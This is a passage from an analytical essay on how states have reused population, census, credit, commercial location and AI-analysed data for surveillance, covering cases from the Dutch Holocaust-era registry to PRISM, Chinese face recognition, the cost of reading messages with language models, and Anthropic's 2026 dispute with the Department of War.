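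Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered people with Jewish ancestry to register. About 160,000 did. The existing cards recorded religion, so officials could use them to check on anyone who did not register. Lentz then designed an identity card that was unusually hard to forge. The occupiers and their helpers murdered about 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* puts the death rate at 73 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, and treats the gap as evidence that registration was effective.

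The difference in Jewish survival between the Netherlands and Belgium is only limited evidence for the effect of population records. Belgian municipalities also kept population registers. The German administration in the Netherlands was civilian and closely tied to the SS, whereas the army ran Belgium, and Dutch officials were notably compliant. Survival also varied widely between Dutch provinces that used the same cards. The historian Marnix Croes attributes part of that variation to how hard the local police hunted people in hiding (*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, 2006). In eastern Europe the Germans killed whole communities without any such register.

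So the register was not needed for the genocide, but it very probably made deportation faster and hiding harder. The Dutch resistance thought so too, and in March 1943 its members attacked the Amsterdam registry and destroyed around 15 per cent of the records.

Dutch residents knew about the register and mostly accepted it. But they had reported their religion to an elected government in peacetime, and a government they had never chosen later used the information against them.

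### The US census of 1940

*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes how governments have used population statistics against the people counted. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson's research on the 1940 US census provides an American example. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau quickly produced counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, in some cities down to the block. The army used these counts to plan the forced removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast, roughly two thirds of them US citizens.

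These tables contained no names, so the Bureau could say it had kept its promise of confidentiality. But the army meant to remove everyone in the group, so a count by neighbourhood was enough. A law of March 1942 then allowed the Bureau to pass individual records to other agencies. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson published documents showing that in August 1943 the Bureau had given the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

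The army could have managed without the census. It posted exclusion orders in the streets and told everyone of Japanese ancestry to report, and the government had other lists of non-citizens. The census tables mainly helped the army draw boundaries and plan transport. In Hawaii, the authorities decided against mass removal even though the same census had counted about 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry there, more than on the mainland. They interned fewer than two thousand, partly because the islands' economy depended on these workers.

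The government took the census openly, but it required people to answer and made them a promise. It then changed the terms on which they had accepted the count. The Census Bureau's director apologised in 2000.

### Credit files

Credit bureaus are an early American example of records passing from companies to the state. Lenders set them up to find out who paid their debts, and some of their files also covered character, drinking and domestic life. Josh Lauer's history *Creditworthy* (2017) describes bureaus opening these files to the FBI and the police long before they used computers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limited the practice by listing the purposes for which a bureau may release a full report. But the act still lets any government agency obtain a person's name, addresses and employers, past and present. Amendments in 1996 and 2001 let the FBI, and then other agencies investigating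 international terrorism, demand more information without a court order.

The reuse later spread to records that had little to do with borrowing. In 2021 the Washington Post reported that US immigration officers had been searching a commercial database with more than 400 million names, addresses and service records from over 80 utility companies. Much of the data came from an exchange that Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, managed so that utilities could check new customers. After Senator Ron Wyden objected, the exchange agreed to stop reselling the data.

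In most of these investigations the files were a convenience, since an agent who wants an address can also ask a landlord, an employer or a court. The utility records made a larger difference because people who avoid banks and government offices still need electricity, and no other single source would have located so many of them so easily. Acceptance was also weakest here, since many borrowers before 1970 did not know that a file on them existed, and a customer who connects the gas has hardly agreed to help immigration officers find the household.

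### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance from the tax authority. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning risk-classification model to score how likely each application was to be wrong. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, and Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no explanation of why the model had picked a family. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

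Officials applied the rules so strictly that a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, could cost a family the whole year's allowance. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many lost homes, jobs or marriages. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

This could have happened without the score. Officials also targeted families because of the childminding agency they used, without using the model, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined a parent they had picked at random. The scoring directed checks towards some families and made that choice difficult to challenge.

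This case is also an imperfect example of function creep. Parents knew that the authority held their data and accepted that it would check for fraud, which is a normal part of paying benefits, but they did not know about the risk score. Only some of the data changed purpose, chiefly nationality, which the authority needed to determine eligibility and then treated as a sign of risk. The harm came from a state using its own files for roughly their original purpose, so a ban on reuse would have prevented only part of it.

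### The registers that nobody abused

Four cases of harm are weak evidence about registers in general. Denmark and Sweden have kept detailed population registers for decades and use them to run health care, pensions and elections. Seltzer and Anderson themselves stress how much public health and welfare depend on population data. Lacking a record can also cause serious harm. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had not had their births registered, which can later keep them out of school or leave them unable to prove their age. Reusing records can expose injustice. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reanalysed the records behind an American health-risk score and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

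This reply refutes the claim that records are always used against people. It doesn't settle whether a given register is worth its risk, because abuses are rare but can be catastrophic, and a register may outlast the government that set it up. People may also act on a suspected use of records, even if that use never happens. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would punish them as suppliers of data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but Kornweitz points out that the workers were in danger anyway.

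It is therefore useful to ask what a register contains and how long it keeps that information. Dutch town halls could still have used registration cards that had no field for religion. Dutch municipalities stopped recording the second nationality of Dutch citizens in 2014, but the data-protection authority found that in May 2018 the tax authority's benefits system still listed about 1.4 million people as dual nationals.

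## The case that states led and companies followed

Governments built the Dutch registry and the US census without help from advertisers. Some of Zuboff's critics argue that governments also built, funded and protected the commercial data economy. If they are right, company tracking is a product of state power and cannot have prepared the way for it, and a history that starts with Google in 2000 leaves out several decades.

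### What governments paid for

Much of the technology that finds a phone's location and sends it to a data broker began as a government project. The US military built the GPS satellites that let a phone work out where it is. The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded to link computers at universities and government sites. Herman Hollerith developed his punch-card machines for the 1890 US census, and his company later became part of IBM. Google's search engine came out of a Stanford project with money from the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon and NASA, as Sergey Brin and Larry Page acknowledged in their 1998 paper on it.

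Foster and McChesney's *Surveillance Capitalism*, published in the socialist magazine Monthly Review in 2014, turned this kind of history into a theory. It appeared before Zuboff made the term famous with a different meaning. The essay starts with American planners in 1944 and 1945, who worried that the Depression might return without wartime orders because industry could now produce far more than people were likely to buy. In their account, military spending and marketing absorbed the surplus, and finance joined them after the 1970s. All three needed information about people, since security agencies wanted to find enemies, marketers wanted to find buyers, and lenders wanted to know who would repay.

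In 1946 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, called for permanent contracts between the army and civilian scientists, universities and industry. By 1962 the military and the space programme accounted for 56 per cent of the American electronics industry's sales. Neil McElroy, who proposed ARPA as defence secretary in 1957, had previously run Procter & Gamble, a pioneer of market research. The National Science Foundation later paid for the backbone of a civilian computer network, and private companies took it over in 1995.

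The military also used computers to watch Americans long before anyone sold an ad online. In 1970 and 1971, the public learned that the army kept files on more than seven million citizens, including people who had marched against the Vietnam War. The army said it had destroyed its file on "subversives", but Foster and McChesney quote a 1975 news report in which intelligence sources said the material had been sent over ARPANET to the NSA in about January 1972.

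The army files show that computerised state surveillance did not need advertising. They don't show that the state created tracking by companies, because paying for a network doesn't determine how people will use it. In 1994 Netscape, a private company, introduced the cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Brin and Page warned in the same 1998 paper that advertising would bias search engines against their users. Public money helped pay for Google's search engine, but private investors pushed the company towards the business that Zuboff describes. In Foster and McChesney's theory, marketers also had their own reasons to study people.

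The claim that governments protected the trade is easier to defend. Kilic, in *The Geopolitics of Surveillance Capitalism*, calls the United States the system's "chief architect" and says that trade rules and weak regulation help support it. For example, the 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars the three governments, with some exceptions, from preventing businesses from moving personal data across their borders. Zuboff describes similar protection in her account of an unwritten bargain after September 2001, so she and her critics disagree less about this than about who started the business.

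### Two objections to Zuboff's history

Rob Lucas's main complaint about Zuboff's 2019 book, in his New Left Review essay, is that it treats the state as a passive bystander that has some bad laws and sometimes follows business. Lucas thinks the state has usually led in American computing, networking, weapons and machine tools. His best example from the data trade is TRW, a company with interests in aerospace, electronics and data processing. In the 1970s it collected records on tens of millions of consumers to sell to lenders, and it also worked closely with the CIA. TRW thus served both lenders and spies a generation before Google, though this does not show that the CIA created the credit business.

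Lucas also attacks the idea of behavioural surplus. Google can use the same record to improve its search engine and to target ads without using it up, so nobody can say where need ends and surplus begins. Zuboff applies the idea to China's social credit system, a group of schemes that reward or punish conduct, although its purpose is social control rather than marketing. Lucas asks what the data is surplus to in that case. He is right that surplus can't be an amount, but it can still describe the purpose the data is used for.

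Lucas argues that a shopper is at least formally free to walk away from a seller, and that advertisers need only predict well enough to make an ad worth buying. He therefore finds company data most troubling when someone uses it outside the market, for instance to track and neutralise protesters before they pose a threat. He concludes that regulating companies will not be enough and that any serious challenge must also take on the surveillance state. His complaint about passivity fits Zuboff's book better than her 2022 paper, in which the security agencies help to block privacy law.

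*Surveillance Capitalism*, a draft paper by the business historian Lipartito (2021), raises a different objection, arguing that capitalism has always involved watching people. Employers monitored free and enslaved workers for centuries. Americans were condemning credit reporting as spying by the mid-nineteenth century, and marketing departments have studied buyers for more than a hundred years. Neither the Pentagon nor Google could have invented a practice that old.

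Lipartito dates states' modern efforts to log and track individuals to the French Revolution. He argues that kings had not needed to know much about each subject, but later governments had to school, conscript and police their citizens without the old authority of church and aristocracy, and so wanted to know more about them. He overstates the contrast, since the Swedish monarchy was already compiling national population statistics in 1749. Still, his longer history makes it hard to name a single starting point in either business or government. A narrower question is whether, in a particular system, the state depended on companies or companies depended on the state.

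### What the Snowden documents showed

The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 are the best evidence on that question for the United States. Snowden's own job was an example of the NSA's dependence on companies, because he worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, one of its contractors. Foster and McChesney put the agency's own staff at up to 30,000 and its contractors' staff at about 60,000.

PRISM, the programme that drew on nine internet companies, caused the most argument. According to one NSA slide, the agency collected data "directly from the servers" of these companies. Snowden described this as direct access, and Foster and McChesney accepted his description, but the companies denied it. In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, gave a fuller account:

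1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence that they want to collect. A secret court reviews the certification and the rules for handling the data, but it does not approve individual targets.
2. NSA analysts choose a foreigner whom they believe to be outside the United States, and identify a "selector", such as that person's email address.
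3. The government, usually through the FBI, sends the selector to the company.
4. The company must hand over communications to and from that selector. These can include messages from Americans who wrote to the target.

The data came from the companies' systems, but the NSA did not browse those systems at will. The companies were also compelled to provide the data. Yahoo fought an order in court in 2008 and lost, and documents unsealed in 2014 show that the government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day if the company refused to comply.

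According to leaked NSA slides on the PRISM programme, Microsoft joined in 2007, Google and Facebook in 2009, and Apple in 2012. Each already had millions of users when it joined. The slides put the programme's cost at about $20 million a year, a small sum for access to so much of the world's email. The NSA could spend so little because the companies had already paid to build the services and store the messages. Advertising was part of the reason they could do so. It let Google launch Gmail in 2004 with a free gigabyte of storage, many times what its rivals offered, and Google encouraged users never to delete anything.

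Companies also supplied data in other ways, some of which came to light through other reporting at the time:

- **Sale.** The CIA paid AT&T more than $10 million a year for records of phone calls.
- **Technical help.** Microsoft worked with the NSA for months so that the agency could still read material in its email and storage services. Microsoft said that it only answered lawful demands.
- **Interception.** The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's own data centres, without telling either company.

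Foster and McChesney quote the phrase "military-digital complex" to describe this closeness between agencies and companies. The interception doesn't fit that description very well, because an agency with unrestricted access to Google's servers would have had little reason to tap its cables. Both companies responded by encrypting the links, which made further interception without their consent harder.

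In December 2013 the Washington Post published slides describing how the NSA and GCHQ used a Google cookie to pick out one person's browser in a mass of internet traffic, so that they could hack it. The Post also reported that the NSA was collecting location data that phone apps sent out for advertising. In both cases, companies built the tracking for commercial reasons and the agencies then used it.

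The American evidence therefore suggests that the government led at first and companies led later. The government paid for early computers and networks, companies used them to build large stores of personal data, and the agencies then turned to companies for that data. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA around the time of the September 2001 attacks, told Lipartito that the agency had to start learning from private companies to keep up. This is one man's recollection of a conversation, but it agrees with the cookie slides.

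### China, where the police supply the data

The strongest evidence for the state-first account comes from China. The police and other public bodies bought the cameras in Chinese streets, and advertising had little to do with it. The state also holds an identity photograph of nearly every adult. Li Keqiang said as premier that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data. The police have many images of the same faces from different angles, which companies need to develop face recognition.

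In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether police data helped Chinese face-recognition firms develop products for other customers. They identified 7,837 of these firms, matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. Of the firms, 1,095 had won at least one such contract. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

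The researchers measured innovation by counting the software that firms must register with a government ministry, and used a machine-learning model to sort it into government, commercial and general software. The effect of the data was hard to isolate because a police contract also brings other benefits, such as money, reputation and connections. The researchers therefore compared firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture, a large administrative district, with many high-resolution cameras per person against firms whose first contract came from a prefecture with few. Both groups had police contracts, but the first had probably gained access to much more video.

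Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor contracts, a gain of 20.2 per cent over the pre-contract level. They also released 2.9 more government products, a gain of 51.9 per cent. The two groups had not been diverging before they won their contracts, which supports the view that the contracts caused the difference. But firms with data-poor contracts also increased their commercial releases by nearly six products in the same period. The richer data therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total rise in commercial products at firms with data-rich contracts. The rest came from winning a police contract of either kind or would have happened anyway.

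The study has two important limits. The researchers did not observe any data transfers, and inferred access from the number of cameras. They also could not distinguish between a firm that reuses police video and one that reuses only an algorithm trained on it. This distinction matters for privacy, though hardly for innovation. If firms receive only the algorithm, nobody outside the police has a copy of the faces, although a shop may be running software trained on them.

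Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether the Chinese state buys face recognition technology to control protest and whether the purchases help the firms that sell it. They used 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of events extracted from news reports. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. As they acquired more of the software, they hired fewer officers, and skilled desk staff made up a larger share of new hires.

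A prefecture that expects unrest might buy the technology whether or not unrest occurs, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people gather but does not directly affect what the police want to buy. They predicted local unrest from the weather combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, which raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The method relies heavily on that combination because the weather alone did not predict local unrest well.

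The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it where the police already had more face-recognition contracts. Contracts held by other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

To measure how firms benefited, the researchers looked at police contracts from prefectures where unrest in the previous quarter had been above the median, which they treated as politically motivated. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent that included commercial software. Firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals across the whole industry.

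The motive behind each contract is an inference, and counting software releases gives minor products the same weight as major ones. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding from their results that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

Even so, the two studies describe the reverse of the order in most versions of the preparation claim. In the advertising trade, companies collect records and government agencies obtain them later. Here the police collect the records, and companies use them to develop products for shops and foreign buyers. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, describe such data as a subsidy to industry and expect a feedback loop, in which better commercial AI improves state surveillance and so produces more data. They also expect censorship to hold back original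 research, but don't test which effect is larger.

Companies still influenced the Chinese state. Firms that won police contracts had, on average, registered about 24 software products before their first contract, including more than nine commercial ones, so the police were buying from an existing industry. Some of that industry's training data came from the commercial web. In 2016 Microsoft released around ten million photographs of about 100,000 people that it had gathered online, and the Financial Times reported in 2019 that SenseTime and Megvii, two suppliers of China's police, had used them. In 2020 Alibaba's payment app carried the first of the "health codes" that local officials used to decide who could move around during the pandemic.

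If online advertising had never existed, China's police would probably still have their cameras and identity photographs, though their software might have come later or worked less well. Commercial data collection therefore seems to have helped with some of the tools, but it seems to have preceded the system as a whole without causing it.

### What survives if the state came first

The claim that companies supplied governments with data holds for the United States. The government had paid for much of the underlying technology, but funding ARPANET did not give the NSA access to people's Gmail. In China, the claim is mostly false for data, because the state collected its own, but partly true for software.

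If states led and companies followed, the claim about law is stronger, but the state shares responsibility with companies for the missing privacy rules. Reformers would then have to persuade the agencies that benefit from the data trade as well as the firms in it.

It is harder to tell whether the claim about acceptance depends on who started. People might grow used to being recorded whoever does the recording, in which case the order would not matter. But governments could also have created a tolerance that companies later benefited from. Someone who has filed tax returns and carried an identity card for decades may see nothing strange in a loyalty card.

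In the Chinese results, fewer protests follow when police buy software, so people's ability to object can shrink without social media or a change in attitudes. Banning advertising profiles would have denied the NSA its Google cookie, but it would not have removed the cameras in Heilongjiang.

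## The case that AI matters more than past tolerance

Chinese police forces hired fewer officers as they bought more face recognition. Some writers think this substitution of software for staff matters more than anything the public had already got used to. They argue that governments have long held more records than they could use, because somebody had to read the letters, watch the tapes and work out which names belonged together. In their view, the need for that labour protected most people, and AI now does the work cheaply.

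### Records that nobody had time to read

James Ball, a British journalist who worked on the Guardian's Snowden reporting, makes the argument plainly in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026). He recalls that the NSA spent billions of dollars on bulk collection, gathered far more than it could analyse, and then struggled to show Congress a success. The one it could offer was a case involving an $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, the Somali terrorist group. London has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the footage, even when the owner of a stolen bicycle wants it checked.

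Ball adds that the world largely shrugged at Snowden's revelations and has become desensitised. But if he is right about the cameras, Londoners have been tolerating footage that nobody looks at. That was fairly sensible, since the system was mostly harmless, but it is weak evidence of how they would feel if software monitored every minute.

Bellaby (2024) describes the same limit in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, calling AI an important solution to intelligence agencies' "data collection bottleneck". Computers had eased part of the problem much earlier, as Clarke saw in 1988. But the matching programs of that time compared one field in a file with another, so they could find a person who appeared on two benefit rolls but couldn't tell a threat from a joke in a letter. A language model can make that distinction fairly well.

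### The price of reading a million people's messages

Suppose a government holds the text messages of one million people, each of whom sends 50 a day. Language models process text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. If a message runs to 30 tokens, then:

1,000,000 people × 50 messages × 30 tokens = 1.5 billion tokens a day

Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The table adds 500 tokens of instructions per person and a daily summary of about 150 words on each.

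| Item | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages | 1.5 billion | $1,500 |
| Reading the instructions | 0.5 billion | $500 |
| Writing a summary of each person | 0.2 billion | $1,000 |
| Total | 2.2 billion | $3,000 |

The total is about $1.1 million a year, or a little over a dollar per person. Rereading everything one person wrote in a year would cost about 55 cents. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens read, so reading the messages alone would have cost $45,000 a day with a less capable model.

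People read about 250 words a minute. At that speed, reading the same messages would take 75,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 9,400 people, even if they took no notes. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was among the most heavily staffed secret police forces in history. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of some 16 million, or about 5,500 per million people, plus well over 150,000 informers. It would have needed nearly twice as many full-time staff per person just to do the reading.

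The comparison overstates the software's advantage, because Stasi officers also recruited informers, interrogated suspects and arrested people. The $3,000 figure excludes the cost of obtaining and storing the messages and paying engineers.

The model's mistakes bring back some of the human work it saves. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning an attack, and on a given day the model flags 90 of them along with one in every thousand of the others. The police then have about 1,090 names to check, roughly eleven in twelve of them innocent. Automated reading helps repression more than counter-terrorism, because a government that wants to know who has been rude about the president has an easier task. Such people are common, and a wrong name does the government little harm, since a few mistaken arrests may frighten people just as well.

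Labour was never the only limit on state surveillance. West Germany was much richer than East Germany and could have paid for a larger force than the Stasi, but its courts, elections and memory of the Gestapo prevented it. AI makes such a force cheaper for any government and has the greatest effect where those barriers are already weak.

### What agencies admit to, and what they could do

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study by a London-based campaign group, examines how intelligence agencies use AI, focusing mostly on Britain. The firmest evidence comes from public statements in 2024 by the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who said their agencies used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas, find important information in large amounts of data and test the secrecy of their own operations.

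Privacy International had to piece together part of its account from leaks, procurement notices and policy papers. It thinks the agencies can "likely" also analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements and identify targets. The group campaigns against such surveillance, but it labels its inferences as such. It also notes that in July 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses, possibly including AI. That funding is better evidence of what the government wants than of what its analysts do.

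For the tasks that current models make cheap, the public evidence varies a good deal.

In early 2025, news outlets reported that the US government was using AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Reviewing the accounts of foreigners whom the government could deport is much narrower than reading a whole population's private messages. Nobody has shown that an American or British agency uses a language model to read messages on that scale, though agencies could now afford it. Daily summaries of every person's life are also only a possibility.

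**Linking accounts to names.** Ball describes how using an anonymous X account to log in to a delivery service, even once, can tie it to a real name and perhaps a home address. Agencies can legally buy the records that reveal this link and match them with an ordinary database. A language model helps when no such record exists. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of real Reddit users and asked it to infer traits such as where they lived, what they earned and their sex. Its first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. These traits don't reveal a person's name, but they narrow the search.

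Police forces already use AI widely to search video. The American company Flock Safety runs a network of number-plate cameras and lets officers search the images by typing a description of a vehicle. British police use camera vans to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ball imagines a system that advises officers in real time whom to grab at a protest. He thinks existing models could do this, but he doesn't point to a force that has tried.

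In Ball's scenario, the FBI spends months building posting histories for hundreds of AI personas, then uses these false identities to enter the Signal and Telegram groups where people organise protests. He calls this a "near-future hypothetical", but a small version exists. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported that Pinal County, Arizona, had signed a $360,000 contract with Massive Blue, which supplies AI personas to police. One persona in its sales material was a student protester. The reporters found no arrests resulting from the product.

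Ball concludes from interviews with police, former spies and people in the AI companies that whether people live under pervasive surveillance is "now a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". He is plainly right about price. But all of these uses are partial, and no agency has publicly joined them into the single system he describes. A police system would also have to identify thousands of people correctly every day, whereas a demonstration has to work only once.

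### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026) compared six AI systems that governments had already put to use. It traced each through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement and testing to its current state, using technical audits, procurement notices, news investigations and official statements.

| System | Country | What it does |
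|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with a police watchlist |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Scores applications for welfare in Amsterdam |
| Lavender | Israel | Marks people in Gaza as suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines records on residents of Xinjiang and flags people to police |
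| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

The researchers found that the same features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ strongly between the two. Authorities centralised administrative records and gave them to police or used them for political punishment. Regulation left gaps. Operators ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge, and developers included traits such as ethnicity that identify vulnerable groups. A system split between many bodies could be as harmful as a centralised one, because no single body was accountable for it.

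The six cases can't show how often government AI turns out this way, because all are systems for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, with enough English-language documents to study. They also include both a welfare check that Amsterdam dropped after a pilot and a system for choosing military targets. Sania and colleagues say they compare the systems' design and deployment, not their scale or impact.

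Their account partly supports the view that AI is what changed. They write that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of surveillance, but that it does not originate authoritarian practices. The finding about operators also suggests that saving labour has a further drawback, since the officer who was supposed to check the system's output was also one of the few people who could object to it.

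### Anthropic and the Department of War

The question of who can object became a legal fight in 2026. The US Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, including one that barred mass surveillance of Americans.

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The terms were only written promises, because Anthropic could not see what the Department typed into the model and had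 no technical means to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an argument close to Ball's, writing to the Department that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law. If so, the clause would permit a great deal of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered. The company also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended.

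The Department argued that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide how to defend the country. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", said other suppliers had never raised them, and set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" accept.

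The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department. Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

Hegseth then formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged the declarations in two courts.

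- On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under the first law, along with the government-wide ban.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law. Its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, published, identified the refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare as the impetus for Hegseth's decision.
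- On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.
- On 25 September the Washington court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

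On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take it, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. Hegseth's designation under the second law has stayed in force.

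Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to watch Americans in bulk. Judge Lin stressed that the Department could choose any supplier it liked, and her account of the negotiations does not describe any such surveillance under way. But the case does show how little protection a supplier's refusal provides. Secret police forces of the past needed thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, leak or work slowly. A government that buys software to do this work needs a contract, and if one company won't sign, a competitor may. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic's petition warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. That risk could make further refusals less likely.

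The limit also covered only Americans. Privacy International complained in its March 2026 essay *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* that AI companies treat users elsewhere as "acceptable collateral". A ban on the mass surveillance of Americans does not protect a German or Kenyan whose messages an American agency obtains.

### AI still needs something to read

Critics of the data trade reply that a model with no records about people can't be used to watch anybody. Privacy International describes data as the foundation for AI applications, and it had already taken this side in a June 2024 essay, *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has*. In the worked example, the government already has the messages. If the million people used an encrypted service that kept no copies, spending $3,000 a day would not let the government read them.

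The fall in the price of reading strengthens this reply. When reading was expensive, a government with a huge archive and few analysts got little from it, as the NSA found. Now that reading costs a dollar a year for each person, the archive is the scarce part, and it is worth far more to its owner than when it was collected. People who let a company keep five years of their location history to sell advertising, or used a mail service that encouraged them never to delete anything, could not have judged the risk that all of it would be read, because at the time nobody could have done so.

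The two explanations conflict less than they appear to. AI may explain why mass surveillance became affordable in the 2020s, while earlier data collection explains why there was so much to analyse. The claim about public acceptance is the weakest, since both explanations can hold even if nobody approved of the collection, provided the records were kept until the software was available.

But AI also reduces the need for old records, because it can gather new ones. An AI-run persona that joins a protest group can collect information no company ever stored. Cameras with face recognition log who walks past, and in China the police already had their own cameras and identity photographs. Past collection by companies therefore matters most for what people wrote, bought and searched for, and for where their phones have been over the years, because newly installed cameras can't recover that history.

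## Do state systems run on data that companies collected?

A police analyst can do little with a broker's raw location data, where each reading is one row among billions. Surveillance firms sell searchable maps of this data, and American immigration agents now use one. The same agents also search records that no advertiser collected, such as health insurance records, so it takes some work to tell how much the purchased data contributes.

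### From a broker's row to a front door

The best documented of these search tools is Webloc. Penlink, a company in Lincoln, Nebraska, sells it to police forces, armed forces and intelligence services. Researchers at the University of Toronto pieced together how it works in Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), using leaked sales documents, contracts and release notes, most of them from 2021 to 2023. An analyst with a licence can do the following:

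1. Draw a boundary on a map and choose a period. Webloc lists the phones whose apps reported a position inside it.
2. Draw a second boundary somewhere else, to find the phones that turned up in both places.
3. Open one phone's history, which can go back three years. In one sales screenshot, the apps on a man's phone in Abu Dhabi had sent 81 GPS positions in five days, and Webloc had placed him another 110 times from nearby Wi-Fi networks.
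4. Look at where the phone spends its nights and its working days, which are probably the owner's home and workplace.

A phone's advertising code contains no name, but a home address usually leads to one, and the sales document describes identifying the phone's owner as vital. This work takes only sorting and counting, not AI, and computers could have done it decades ago if anyone had supplied the coordinates.

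A reseller told El Salvador's police in 2021 that Webloc covered 500 million devices worldwide. Penlink told Citizen Lab that the product now holds only locations and device codes, and that its suppliers obtain users' consent through the SDKs in their apps. Citizen Lab could not confirm this or identify the suppliers.

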